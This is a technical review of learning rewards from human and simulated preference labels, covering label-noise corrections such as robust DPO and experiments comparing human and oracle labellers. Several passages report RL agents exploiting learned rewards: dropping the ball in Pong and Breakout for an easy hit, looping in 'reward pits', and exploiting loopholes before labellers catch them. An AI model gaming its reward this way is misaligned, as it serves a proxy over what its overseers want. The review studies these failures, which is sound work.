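Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, robust DPO trained on labels with a flip rate of ε needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as plain DPO on clean labels. This is 1.2 times as many at a 5% flip rate, 1.6 at 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that most real annotation noise falls between 5% and 20%, so the increase would usually be moderate.

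They object that both the corrected prediction and the conservative loss are biased, because their averages over flipped labels differ from the clean loss. This bias is less serious for the corrected prediction. With the right ε and unlimited data, its loss is still lowest when P equals the true preference probability, whereas the smoothed loss is not.

### Tests of the corrections

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on completing film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, and they kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. They then reversed each of 10,000 training labels with a probability of 40%. The figures are average true rewards after training, either with DPO or with a separate reward network followed by reinforcement learning:

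| Labels and loss | DPO | Separate reward network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, plain loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, plain loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, robust loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The robust loss did best in both columns. Smoothing helped the reward network but hurt DPO. The 40% flip rate is far above the 5–10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed in people, so the robust loss would probably have a smaller advantage with ordinary human labels. The learner was also given the exact flip rate.

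The error rate in real comparisons of chatbot answers was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best accuracy on held-out comparisons with 0.1. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate against the human-preferred answers improved over the starting model by 51% with robust DPO, 46% with plain DPO and 39% with conservative DPO. They chose the error rate using robust DPO and reused it for conservative DPO, which may have put conservative DPO at a disadvantage.

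These experiments didn't include the corrected prediction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does include it, under the name Copas, in simulations where the true parameters are known. Its new method had the lowest error, and the table shows how much higher the error of the others was:

| Method | Random flips | Flips that depend on the pair's features |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected prediction | 0.004 | 0.004 |
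| Robust DPO | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Plain DPO | 0.251 | 0.141 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.293 | 0.177 |

This result favours the 2017 form over smoothing by a wide margin, but the error measure explains part of the difference. It counts a wrong scale as an error, and smoothing shrinks the scale by design. A measure based only on the ranking of answers might show a smaller difference. Every method also had clean validation data for tuning, which real projects rarely have.

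### What happens when the assumed rate is wrong

With unlimited labels on a pair, the effect of a wrong assumption is easy to calculate. If the labeller records A with frequency m and the learner assumes a flip rate of ε, the fitted preference probability is

P = (m − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Robust DPO has the same solution, because it makes the same correction on average. The table applies it to a labeller who flips 10% of answers, for two pairs with true gaps of 1.39 and 10. Without flips, this labeller would prefer the better segment 80% of the time in the first pair and almost always in the second:

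| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap, true gap 1.39 | Fitted gap, true gap 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 2.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.19 | 2.83 |
| 0.10 | 1.39 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 2.20 | no finite limit |
| 0.30 | no finite limit | no finite limit |

If the assumed rate is too low, the learner underestimates the gaps, especially the large ones. The plain model, which assumes no flips, estimates the second gap as only about twice the first, when it is seven times the first. The 2017 assumption of 5% helps only a little here. If the assumed rate is too high, the learner treats moderate preferences as certain. In all these cases it still ranks the segments correctly but gets the sizes of the rewards wrong. Real experiments have few labels per pair, so a flexible network may also get the order wrong by fitting individual wrong labels.

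Overestimating the flip rate is riskier with robust DPO than with the corrected prediction. If the labels come from an oracle and the learner assumes 5% flips, the corrected prediction's gradient on a clear pair fades as the reward gap grows, but robust DPO's gradient is always at least 0.056 per label, so the gap keeps widening and the loss can fall forever. The proofs rule this out by assuming bounded rewards, so in practice something else has to limit the rewards. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 5% flips even in their oracle experiments, but they used the corrected prediction and penalized large rewards.

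### Estimating the flip rate

Instead of assuming a rate, a learner can estimate it from the comparisons. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, did this with 3,504 labels from scientists who compared the electronic structures of crystals. They used the formula ε + (1 − 2ε)P with an unknown ε, in these steps:

1. They trained a reward network together with a provisional flip rate on four fifths of the comparisons.
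2. They froze the network and calculated the reward gaps for the remaining fifth.
3. On these held-out pairs, they estimated the flip rate again, along with the scale of the gaps.
4. They repeated this so that each fifth was held out once.

The held-out pairs are essential because the network fitted its training labels almost perfectly, including the wrong ones. Judged on the training labels, the scientists would seem to make hardly any mistakes.

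The flip rate ε must also be below one half, since reversing every label and every reward would otherwise explain the data equally well. Some pairs must have a P different from 0.5, because flipping the answers at 0.5 leaves the probability unchanged, so those pairs carry no information about ε. The scale must be limited too, because it could grow towards infinity if the gaps separate the labels almost perfectly. Okabe and colleagues used a prior that favours values near an initial guess.

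They estimated that about 5% of the labels were reversed, the same rate that Christiano and colleagues had assumed for people watching video clips. If they had counted every disagreement with a hand-written score for the crystals as a mistake, the rate would have been 21%. But the scientists agreed with one another more than they would have if their disagreements with the score were independent errors, which suggests that they shared a standard the score didn't capture.

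The estimate depends on the quality of the reward gaps, since the method counts whatever the network can't explain as labeller error. Okabe and colleagues checked this by reversing 0, 5, 10 or 20% of a set of computed labels. When they replaced their reward gaps with a cruder approximation used for image-generating models, the estimated flip rate was 18 to 21 percentage points too high at every level. The estimate can also be too low if all the labellers make the same systematic mistake, because the network can learn that mistake as a preference.

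### Flip rates that vary

A single flip rate assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows different rates in the two directions. Suppose labellers record a preference for A as a preference for B 10% of the time, and make the opposite error 2% of the time. If A and B are equally good, labellers then record a preference for A in 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 46% of comparisons, and a learner that assumes equal rates would score B slightly higher.

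*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) goes further and uses an additional neural network to estimate a flip probability for each pair from the content of the two answers and how they relate. This could account for some comparisons being easier to get wrong than others, and it avoids having to discard or relabel suspect answers. But it also makes the estimates harder to determine. If labellers record A 30% of the time on a certain kind of pair, the true preference for A could be 30% with no flips, 17% with a flip rate of 0.2, or zero with a flip rate of 0.3. The labels for those pairs fit all three equally well, so choosing between them requires assumptions about how flip rates and rewards vary across pairs.

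## Human and oracle labels compared in the 2017 and 2018 experiments

A flip rate accounts for accidental labeling errors. People's labels can also disagree with the true reward consistently, because people want something slightly different or notice things in a clip that earned no points. The 2017 and 2018 experiments gave early evidence of this by training some agents on human labels and others on oracle labels, then scoring all of them on the hidden reward.

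### The 2017 comparison

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. They also trained agents with 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels per robotics task and 3,300 or 5,500 per Atari game. The oracle results are averages of five runs in robotics and three in Atari, while each human result is from a single run.

Hired contractors gave most of the human labels. Because time was short, an author labelled two of the eight robotics tasks, Reacher (a robot arm reaches for a target) and Cheetah (a robot runs). The results for those two tasks therefore rely on labels from someone who knew how the algorithm worked.

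The contractors worked from a sentence or two per task. Shortened, some of the instructions were:

| Task | What to prefer |
|---|---|
| Cheetah | Moving to the right as fast as possible |
| Hopper | First, the robot's centre moving to the right; if roughly tied, the higher centre |
| Ant | First, standing upright or, failing that, a high centre; if tied, moving faster to the right |
| Reacher | The arm close to the target; a middling distance throughout beats near for a while and far for a while |
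| Enduro | Passing as many cars as possible and not getting passed |
| Breakout | Hitting the ball, breaking blocks and not letting the ball fall |
| Q*bert | Changing the colour of as many blocks as possible without falling off or running into enemies |

Under another rule for the games, a clip counted as "definitely bad" if it might contain even one frame of the character dying, and as average play if it began after the death.

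The Cheetah instruction nearly matches the coded reward, but the Ant instruction ranks staying upright above speed. Ant's coded reward added a bonus for staying upright to the points for speed, so an oracle could prefer a toppled robot that slid fast enough, while a human following the instruction would prefer an upright robot to a toppled one whatever their speeds.

### How much a human label was worth

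On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as oracle labels to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they did significantly better than oracle labels. In most Atari games, 5,500 human labels did as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse. They often did about as well as 3,300 oracle labels, and in those cases one human label was worth about 0.6 oracle labels.

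These exchange rates are rough, because each human run could be compared with only two or three oracle budgets. They also mean little where the oracle's result didn't depend on the budget. In Pong, for example, both oracle budgets led to about the same final score, so a human run that matched one would also have matched the other.

An exchange rate between human and oracle labels also suggests that the human labels were worse, but this may not be the reason for the gap. Christiano and colleagues offered three possible explanations: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run, and the uneven pace of labelling. The first two concern the answers people gave, while the third concerns which clips they saw.

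People also had less information than the oracle. According to the Pendulum instructions, they would often answer "can't tell" because the pendulum could be off the side of the screen. An oracle can still read its position there. If these discarded answers counted towards the 700 comparisons, the human run learned from fewer labels than the oracle run it was compared with.

### Ant, Enduro and Q*bert

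Christiano and colleagues attributed the human advantage on Ant to the instruction about standing upright, which turned out to be useful reward shaping. Shaping rewards the agent for intermediate progress, so that it doesn't have to reach the final goal by chance. The upright bonus in the coded reward had the same purpose but worked less well. The human advantage therefore depended partly on how the instructions were written. An oracle programmed with the same priorities might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

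In Enduro, the 2017 agents rarely passed another car by chance, and people tended to prefer any progress towards passing one. The agent trained on their preferences did better than one trained on the true reward with the same algorithm, and about as well as DQN, another reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the true reward. Leike and colleagues described the result as superhuman.

In 2018, a DQN-based agent did well in Enduro with oracle labels alone, and human labels no longer had a clear advantage. This suggests that the oracle's labels were not the main obstacle in 2017, and that human labels had made up for a weakness in how the earlier agent explored.

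In Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, while agents trained on oracle labels eventually performed almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of this game can be confusing and hard to judge. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the 2018 clips were just as short and human labels then did about as well as oracle labels. The 2018 agents also learned from recorded human play, which helped greatly in Q*bert, so they may have depended less on the labels.

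### The 2018 comparison

Ibarz and colleagues tested nine games, six of the 2017 games and three that are hard to explore (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). They used human labels only when combining preferences with recorded demonstrations, with budgets of 6,800 and 3,400 labels. The labellers were again contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and they had to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. Each game and budget had one run with human labels and three with oracle labels.

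Human labels did better than oracle labels only in Beamrider. They did about equally well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Agents trained on oracle labels mastered Pong with very small preference budgets, whereas agents trained on human labels still improved significantly when the budget doubled.

A peer reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues thought that human labels nearly always did worse than oracle labels. The reviewer couldn't tell whether the labellers were inexperienced or whether people are bad at giving preferences. Ibarz and colleagues' analysis of the learned rewards suggests that the labellers may instead have consistently taught the agent something other than the game's score.

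### Four sources of failure

A low game score can have four causes. The first two can occur with any labels, and the last two only with human ones:

| Cause | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The reward network fits the labels poorly | A reward learned from oracle labels doesn't track the game score |
| The agent fails to maximise the learned reward | The learned reward tracks the game score, but the agent still scores badly |
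| The labeller makes mistakes | Adding random errors to oracle labels causes a similar drop |
| The labeller has a different goal | The human-trained reward departs from the game score in a consistent direction |

Ibarz and colleagues separated these causes by plotting learned reward against game score. Because the reward learned from oracle labels tracked the score reasonably well in most games, poor fitting was an unlikely cause. The reward learned from human labels came from the same kind of network, so they attributed any further mismatch to labeling mistakes or a different goal. Their runs with deliberate errors in the oracle labels helped distinguish the two.

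In Enduro, the human-trained and oracle-trained rewards both tracked the score well. In Q*bert, the human-trained reward missed fine distinctions over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but it tracked the score about as well as the oracle-trained reward over 1,000 steps. The pattern was similar in Hero. In Montezuma's Revenge, only the oracle-trained reward succeeded. The team attributed the human-trained reward's failure to both label errors and a different goal.

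However, the plots compare human and oracle labels under different conditions. The oracle-trained reward came from the best of three runs, while the human-trained reward came from the only run available. Even if human and oracle labels were equally good, a single human run would fall below the best of three oracle runs 75% of the time. The oracle runs in the plots also had the automatic labels from demonstrations, which improved performance in Montezuma's Revenge and may account for part of the gap there.

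### When labellers teach a different goal

In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. The clips showed so few points being scored that deaths probably stood out as the main thing to judge. The labellers' preference was reasonable, and the 2017 instructions had called a visible death bad in any game. But the labellers probably didn't want an agent that hardly moves.

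In Pong and Breakout, people prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent sometimes dropped the ball because play then restarted with an easy hit. Dropping the ball increases the total learned reward whenever the learned reward for the hit is larger than the learned penalty for the drop.

When neither of two Pong clips contains a point, the oracle labels them a tie, but a person can see that one agent returned the ball and the other did nothing useful. The 2017 instructions for Breakout mentioned hitting the ball first. If the 2018 contractors received the same text, the instructions may have contributed to the mismatch.

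This kind of failure has no exchange rate, because extra labels only teach the preference for ball contact more accurately.

### What the designs can support

Using only one human run per task is a serious weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters (2017)* describes ten TRPO training runs on the HalfCheetah robot that differed only in their random seeds. Christiano and colleagues also used TRPO for their robots. When the ten runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Comparing one human run with the average of five oracle runs therefore can't establish a moderate difference on any one task.

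*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, which describes an attempt to reproduce the 2017 work by OpenAI and DeepMind, gives another example. In a task that involved moving a dot to the centre of a square, a successful run was repeated three times with the same settings, and only one of the three repeats succeeded. The published code for the reproduction lists only simulated preferences for the dot task and Pong, and only human preferences for staying level with other cars in Enduro, so its main results don't include a new comparison between human and oracle labels.

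The number of games favouring each kind of label is weak evidence. The 2018 experiments showed four clear differences, three of them in the oracle's favour. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur in 10 cases out of 16. The agents' behaviour is better evidence, because a passive agent and one that drops the ball for an easy hit both match what the labellers had favoured.

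The instructions limit the conclusions in a different way. A contractor who follows the rule to prefer faster movement to the right shows that people can apply a stated rule to video clips. The experiment then says little about what people would want without the rule. Later experiments confirm that the way researchers ask affects the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rewards in a small delivery game and randomly assigned them to different labelling screens:

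- Some people saw each clip's total reward, without being told to use it. Their answers fitted a model based on total reward better than the control group's did.
- Others saw each clip's regret, its shortfall from the best available behaviour. Their answers fitted a model based on regret better.
- In another experiment, only the wording of the question changed. This also moved answers towards the intended standard, but the effect was significant only in some cases.

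Making people answer more like the assumed model didn't always improve the learned reward. In a test with ten people per group, training people to judge by total reward made their answers fit that model better, but the rewards learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

In 2018, the oracle also labelled new clips more often than people did, after every round of 100,000 steps rather than about every 12 rounds. In the human runs, an agent that found a loophole in its learned reward could exploit it for up to about 1.2 million steps before a person labelled the relevant clips. An oracle with the same delay would have shown how much this mattered.

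The humans and the oracle also labelled different clips. Once their labels differ, they lead to different rewards and policies, which then produce different clips to label. In the 2017 Enduro experiment, the agent trained on human labels learned to pass cars, so its labellers could compare good driving with better driving, while the oracle mostly compared clips of poor driving. A bad start to training can lead to uninformative clips in the same way.

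The final scores therefore measure the combined effect of the answers, their timing and the clips. To isolate the effect of the answers, researchers could have an oracle relabel the same clips that people judged and train a second reward network on the oracle's answers.

### Why people can outperform a perfect labeller

An oracle's labels never contradict the true reward, so human labels can't be more accurate by that standard. When agents trained on human labels score higher for reasons other than chance, the labels must have helped in some way other than accuracy. OpenAI suggested that people sometimes shape the reward better than the person who coded it. A peer reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues suspected that people judge not only reward but also value, or how promising a situation is for the future, which could make the resulting reward easier to learn from.

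Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward. Take a task in which every step costs 1 point until the agent reaches a goal, and compare two clips of two steps each:

| Clip | True return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps straight towards the goal | −2 | 0 |
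| Two steps straight away from it | −2 | 4 |

The second clip's regret is 4 because the agent wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. An oracle labels this pair a tie, while a person who judges by regret prefers the first clip.

From such answers, the reward network learns an approximation of the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

V*(s) is the best return the agent can expect from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the best it can expect after taking action a there. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. In the example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, while the true reward is −1 for both. An agent trained on the advantage therefore gets information about which direction is better at every step, while an agent trained on the true reward has to find the goal first.

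Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward is a form of potential shaping, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. A learned advantage contains errors but can still speed up learning. Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward across 100 tasks. Their preferences were simulated, noise-free and very numerous (100,000), so the result shows that this kind of shaping can help but doesn't prove that it made human labels outperform oracle labels in Beamrider. Ibarz and colleagues said that difference was "probably" due to shaping.

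Real people may not judge by exact regret either. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF (2025)* reports a human study in which people's beliefs about what an agent could do affected their preferences. Still, shaping would fit the later finding by Metcalf and colleagues that human labels led to better performance early in training and simulated labels did so at the end. Credit for partial progress helps most before the agent has found the goal, and differences between the labeller's goal and the true reward matter more once the agent is good at maximising the learned reward.

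Shaping can also trap an agent. Ibarz and colleagues thought human labels might work especially well in games that are hard to explore, because people could reward promising moves. Their labellers did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, but this led the agent to repeat fruitless behaviour in what the team called "reward pits".

A reward for progress can have this effect if the agent can collect it repeatedly. Suppose a learned reward gives +1 for approaching a door and −0.5 for backing away. The agent can then earn 0.5 per round trip by stepping back and forth without getting anywhere. With exact potential-based shaping and no discounting, the bonus and the penalty would cancel.

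Knox and colleagues found that such loops also mattered in their simulations. They compared using the learned advantage as a reward with choosing the action that had the highest advantage. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which approach did better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total reward and whether the best policy would end the episode. A loop with a positive total encourages the agent to keep repeating it, which is harmful if the task requires the agent to finish.

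## Later measurements of how human labels differ from oracle labels

In the 2017 and 2018 experiments, people and oracles judged different clips, so a difference in score could come from the clips as well as from the answers. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple avoided this problem in the first round of their 2024 experiment by having people and an oracle label the same pairs. They also asked 50 people about every pair, so it is possible to measure how much people agree with one another.

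### Fifty people per comparison

The experiment used Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. For each task, the team trained agents on human labels, on oracle labels and directly on the true reward. After 10,000 steps of exploration, the agents that learned from preferences received 100 labels, then another 100 every 20,000 steps until they had 1,000 at step 190,000. Training ended at step 500,000.

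In each round, the crowd judged 200 pairs of clips. Participants read a description of the task and could prefer either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell". The most common answer became the pair's label. The crowd rejected at most 27 pairs in any round as impossible to judge, which left the team at least 173 from which to draw its 100 labels. Altogether, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements. At the rate Ibarz and colleagues assumed, that many judgements would take about 370 hours.

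The table gives normalised returns, averaged over the period up to the last round of labels and over the rest of training:

| Task | People, up to the last round | Oracle, up to the last round | People, afterwards | Oracle, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on human labels and agents trained on oracle labels performed almost equally well until the last round. After that, the agents trained on human labels fell behind in all three tasks. The standard deviations over ten runs were only 0.03 to 0.05 in this period, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to the random seeds. But all ten runs drew their human labels from the same pool of judged pairs, so the standard deviations may understate how much the results would change with a new crowd of labelers.

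The first round gave the opposite result. Because the agents knew nothing about their tasks yet, the same pairs could serve for all three. The crowd judged which clip showed better standing, which showed better walking and which showed better running, and the oracle then labelled the same pairs. After 20,000 more training steps, the results were:

| Task | Return, human labels | Return, oracle labels | Label agreement |
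|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Human labels did better than oracle labels in every task. The advantage was smallest in running, where people and the oracle agreed least, so low agreement doesn't necessarily lead to a large difference in performance.

Some of the mismatches were ties. The oracle never called a tie in this round, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch, even though nobody had preferred the clip with the lower return. Metcalf and colleagues suggested that ties also explain why the human labels worked better. The early clips showed mostly random movement, and a tie trains the reward network to score two such clips about equally. Relabeling the same clips with an oracle that calls ties on close pairs could test this explanation.

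### How far people agreed with one another

Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement within the crowd with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the probability that two randomly chosen labellers gave the same answer to the same comparison. C is the probability that their answers would match if everyone answered at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance.

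Suppose that 35% of all answers prefer the left clip, 35% prefer the right, 20% are ties and 10% are "cannot tell". Then

C = 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.295

With these proportions, two labellers agree on 37% of comparisons at a kappa of 0.1 and on 61% at a kappa of 0.45. Metcalf and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. Agreement was therefore lowest in the first round, when human labels did better than the oracle's, and highest in the last, just before the agents trained on human labels fell behind.

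A majority label can be accurate even when kappa is low, because a majority vote is more reliable than one person's answer. If 50 people choose between two clips and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 92% of the time (counting an even split as half right). Most experiments collect only one person's answer for each pair, so their labels probably contain more random mistakes than these did.

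It might seem sensible to keep only the pairs on which people agree. The team tried this with the first round's labels, training agents on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 random ones:

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

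The pairs with the least agreement were clearly the worst to learn from, but the pairs with the most agreement were worse than random pairs in two tasks. One possible reason is that people agree most when one clip is obviously better, so the network may learn little from these pairs about finer differences. The test covers only the start of training, when few pairs produced strong agreement.

### Whether an oracle is a fair proxy until late in training

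Metcalf and colleagues concluded that results obtained with oracle labels probably carry over to human labels until the final round of feedback. The returns support this for the average agent. But the final round came at step 190,000, so the oracle was a poor proxy for the remaining 62% of training. Many studies report performance at the end of training, when the gap was largest. A researcher who tested only with an oracle would have expected a standing agent to reach 0.96 of the reference return, but an agent trained with human labels reached 0.61.

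According to the team, the gap arises because people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. The results for standing also fit two other explanations: the crowd shared an idea of good standing that differs from the coded reward, or many people misread the same clips in the same way. Over the whole of training, the crowd matched the oracle less often in standing than in the other two tasks, yet people increasingly agreed with one another about standing and called fewer ties. Independent slips are unlikely to have caused this pattern, because a vote among 50 people should remove most of them.

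The example walking agent that Metcalf and colleagues showed was technically running, because both feet left the ground at once. Training on the crowd's preferences had produced fast forward movement, but not quite walking.

### Whether the labeller changes which method wins

Researchers mainly use oracles to compare algorithms. An oracle can still do this if human labels lower every score, as long as the algorithms rank in the same order. Metcalf and colleagues tested only one algorithm, so their experiment can't show whether the ranking would change.

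Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, compared three kinds of reward network using both human and oracle labels. The simplest network rates each step separately. A recurrent network also uses the earlier steps of the clip. The Preference Transformer uses the earlier steps too, and in addition gives each step a weight, so that its predicted preference depends on

Σₜ w(t) × r(t)

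Here r(t) is the learned reward at step t, and w(t) is the weight of that step in the overall judgement. The weights let a fall count for more than an uneventful step, as it may for a person watching.

The researchers labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves, using three-second clips. All the agents learned from recorded behaviour with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives averages over four datasets in each group, as normalised scores for the maze and locomotion tasks and success rates for the robot arm:

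| Tasks | Labeller | Simple network | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | People | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Oracle | 26 | 39 | 50 | 59 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Hopping and walking | Oracle | 80 | 86 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |
| Robot arm | Oracle | 77 | 73 | 78 | 79 |

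In the hopping and walking tasks, the recurrent network ranked first with oracle labels, but the Preference Transformer did with human labels. This difference in ranking depends on one Hopper dataset, where the Preference Transformer scored 39 with oracle labels and the standard deviations were around 30 points. Without that dataset, the Preference Transformer would have ranked first with both kinds of label.

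The Preference Transformer's lead over the simple network also grew, from less than a point with oracle labels to 21 points with human labels. This change comes from the two Hopper datasets. On one, the Preference Transformer scored low with oracle labels. On the other, the simple network's score fell from 63 with oracle labels to 12 with human labels. The table is therefore better evidence that human labels can badly hurt a particular method on a particular task than that they generally change how methods rank.

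Still, there is a reason to expect some change, because an oracle adds up the rewards of all the steps with equal weight, as the simple network assumes. A test with oracle labels therefore can't show how much this assumption hurts when people judge clips differently. Kim and colleagues plotted how often the oracle and the human labeller agreed, and described their disagreement as "quite high across all tasks". In one maze example, the oracle preferred a robot that was nearer the goal, but the person preferred the other one because the first had flipped over.

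An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, found a change in the opposite direction. Their method, DPPO, uses no reward network and trains the policy to choose actions closer to those in preferred clips than to those in rejected ones. They compared it with two agents that learned from Preference Transformer rewards, one using the reinforcement learning algorithm IQL and the other using CQL. With human labels, the average scores on six locomotion datasets were 79 for DPPO, 68 for the IQL agent and 62 for the CQL agent.

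When An and colleagues switched from human to oracle labels, DPPO and IQL performed about as before, but CQL, already the weakest method, did much worse. The ranking didn't change. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the weaker methods did worse with human labels. Applying a fixed discount to a score obtained with oracle labels therefore cannot give the score to expect with human labels. An and colleagues did not measure how often the human and oracle labels agreed.

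They also found a fault in the maze tasks. The goal changes from episode to episode in the recordings but is always the same in the test environment. When they varied the test goal too, the score of IQL trained on the true reward fell from 62 to 1.5 on one maze. So the maze scores in the table above measure success at a somewhat different task from the one in the recordings, whichever labeller supplied the preferences.

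Studies also collect human labels in very different ways. Metcalf and colleagues used majority votes from an anonymous crowd, while Kim and colleagues labelled the clips themselves because they expected crowd labels to be noisy. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) introduced a shared annotation platform, reusable crowd-labelled datasets and baseline algorithms. According to the paper, the experimental setup and the number of annotators can considerably affect an agent's final performance. One set of human labels may therefore not represent human labels in general.

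Fixed datasets let researchers compare algorithms on the same human answers, but they can't show how people respond to the new behaviour of an agent that is still learning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Decomposition and Foresight* with a prototype that learns directly from its users' preferences. In a study of 18 users, they compared human and simulated labellers on both their choices and the resulting behaviour. The study was between-subjects (each participant took part in only one condition), so differences between individuals could easily make the comparison less precise.

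### A reward that its own designer often contradicted

Merk and colleagues measured disagreement between human and oracle labels using an annotator who had written the reward function, and so was very unlikely to misunderstand the task as a crowd worker might. The task was to fly a small four-rotor drone in repeated vertical circles, a manoeuvre called a powerloop. The reward function gave points for moving along the circle and subtracted points for leaving the circle's plane or giving jerky control commands.

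The annotator saw 1,064 pairs of clips in the simulator, answered "I can't tell" for 64 of them and labelled the remaining 1,000. Together with training, this took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The answers compare with the reward function as follows:

| | Annotator preferred A | Annotator preferred B | Annotator called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward higher for A | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward higher for B | 196 | 238 | 39 |

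Excluding ties, the annotator's labels matched the reward's on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%. Random labels would match about half, and with 924 pairs the difference is much too large to be luck. Still, the annotator had designed the reward, and their labels differed from it on almost two pairs in five.

Merk and colleagues attribute this to the limits of hand-written rewards. They argue that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to express as a reward for each step. They also acknowledge that annotators can see the drone's path but not its energy use or rotation rates, and that the camera angle affects their judgement. Part of the disagreement may therefore resemble the problem with torque penalties in the 2017 robotics tasks, where the reward depended on things that viewers couldn't see.

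Experts still make mistakes, and some of the pairs may have been hard to judge. The method chose some comparisons because its reward networks disagreed about them, and a person may also have found those close. The annotator didn't label any pairs twice for the published comparison, so the 39.3% could include many inconsistent answers.

The policy trained on the human labels flew the powerloop in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone, which is some evidence that the contradictions weren't all noise. If every contradiction were a random flip, the formula from Chowdhury and colleagues for the effect of label noise would suggest that the 924 labels were only as informative as about 42 clean ones. The figure is rough because the formula comes from a different learning method, but 42 labels would be very few for this task. Even agents trained directly on the hand-written reward varied widely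 from run to run, with an average return of 432 and a standard deviation of 191.

Many of the contradicting labels therefore probably contained consistent information about what the annotator wanted. The flight alone doesn't show that human labels were better than the reward, because policies trained on the reward and on oracle labels also flew the manoeuvre, and the annotator chose which saved version of the human-trained policy to use. The team also used human preferences to teach another policy a vertical figure of eight without writing a reward for it, which is a more direct sign of what human labels can add.

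### Labels that contradict the reward more often than not

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report the highest published rates of disagreement between human labels and the true reward, in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*. They examined human labels released by Kim and colleagues for two datasets from the Adroit group of tasks, in which a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom manipulates a pen. In the pen-human dataset, 60% of the labels contradicted the true reward, and in pen-cloned 55% did. Yang and colleagues described the labels as exceptionally noisy.

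Random slips can't explain an underlying disagreement rate above 50%. A labeller who follows the true reward but slips on 20% of pairs contradicts it on those pairs. As the slip rate rises, the labels become less informative, until at 50% they are no more informative than coin tosses. For the rate to exceed 50%, the labeller must tend to prefer the clip with the lower reward. Such labels would be informative again, because reversing them all would make them agree with the reward more often than not.

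An observed rate can exceed 50% by chance, however, and An and colleagues report only 100 pairs in each pen dataset. A labeller choosing at random would contradict the reward on at least 55 of 100 pairs about 18% of the time, and on at least 60 about 3% of the time. The 55% rate could therefore easily be due to chance, and the 60% rate is only moderate evidence that the labellers tended to prefer the option with the lower return. Also, if a tie counts as a contradiction whenever the two returns differ, even a labeller without that tendency could exceed 50%.

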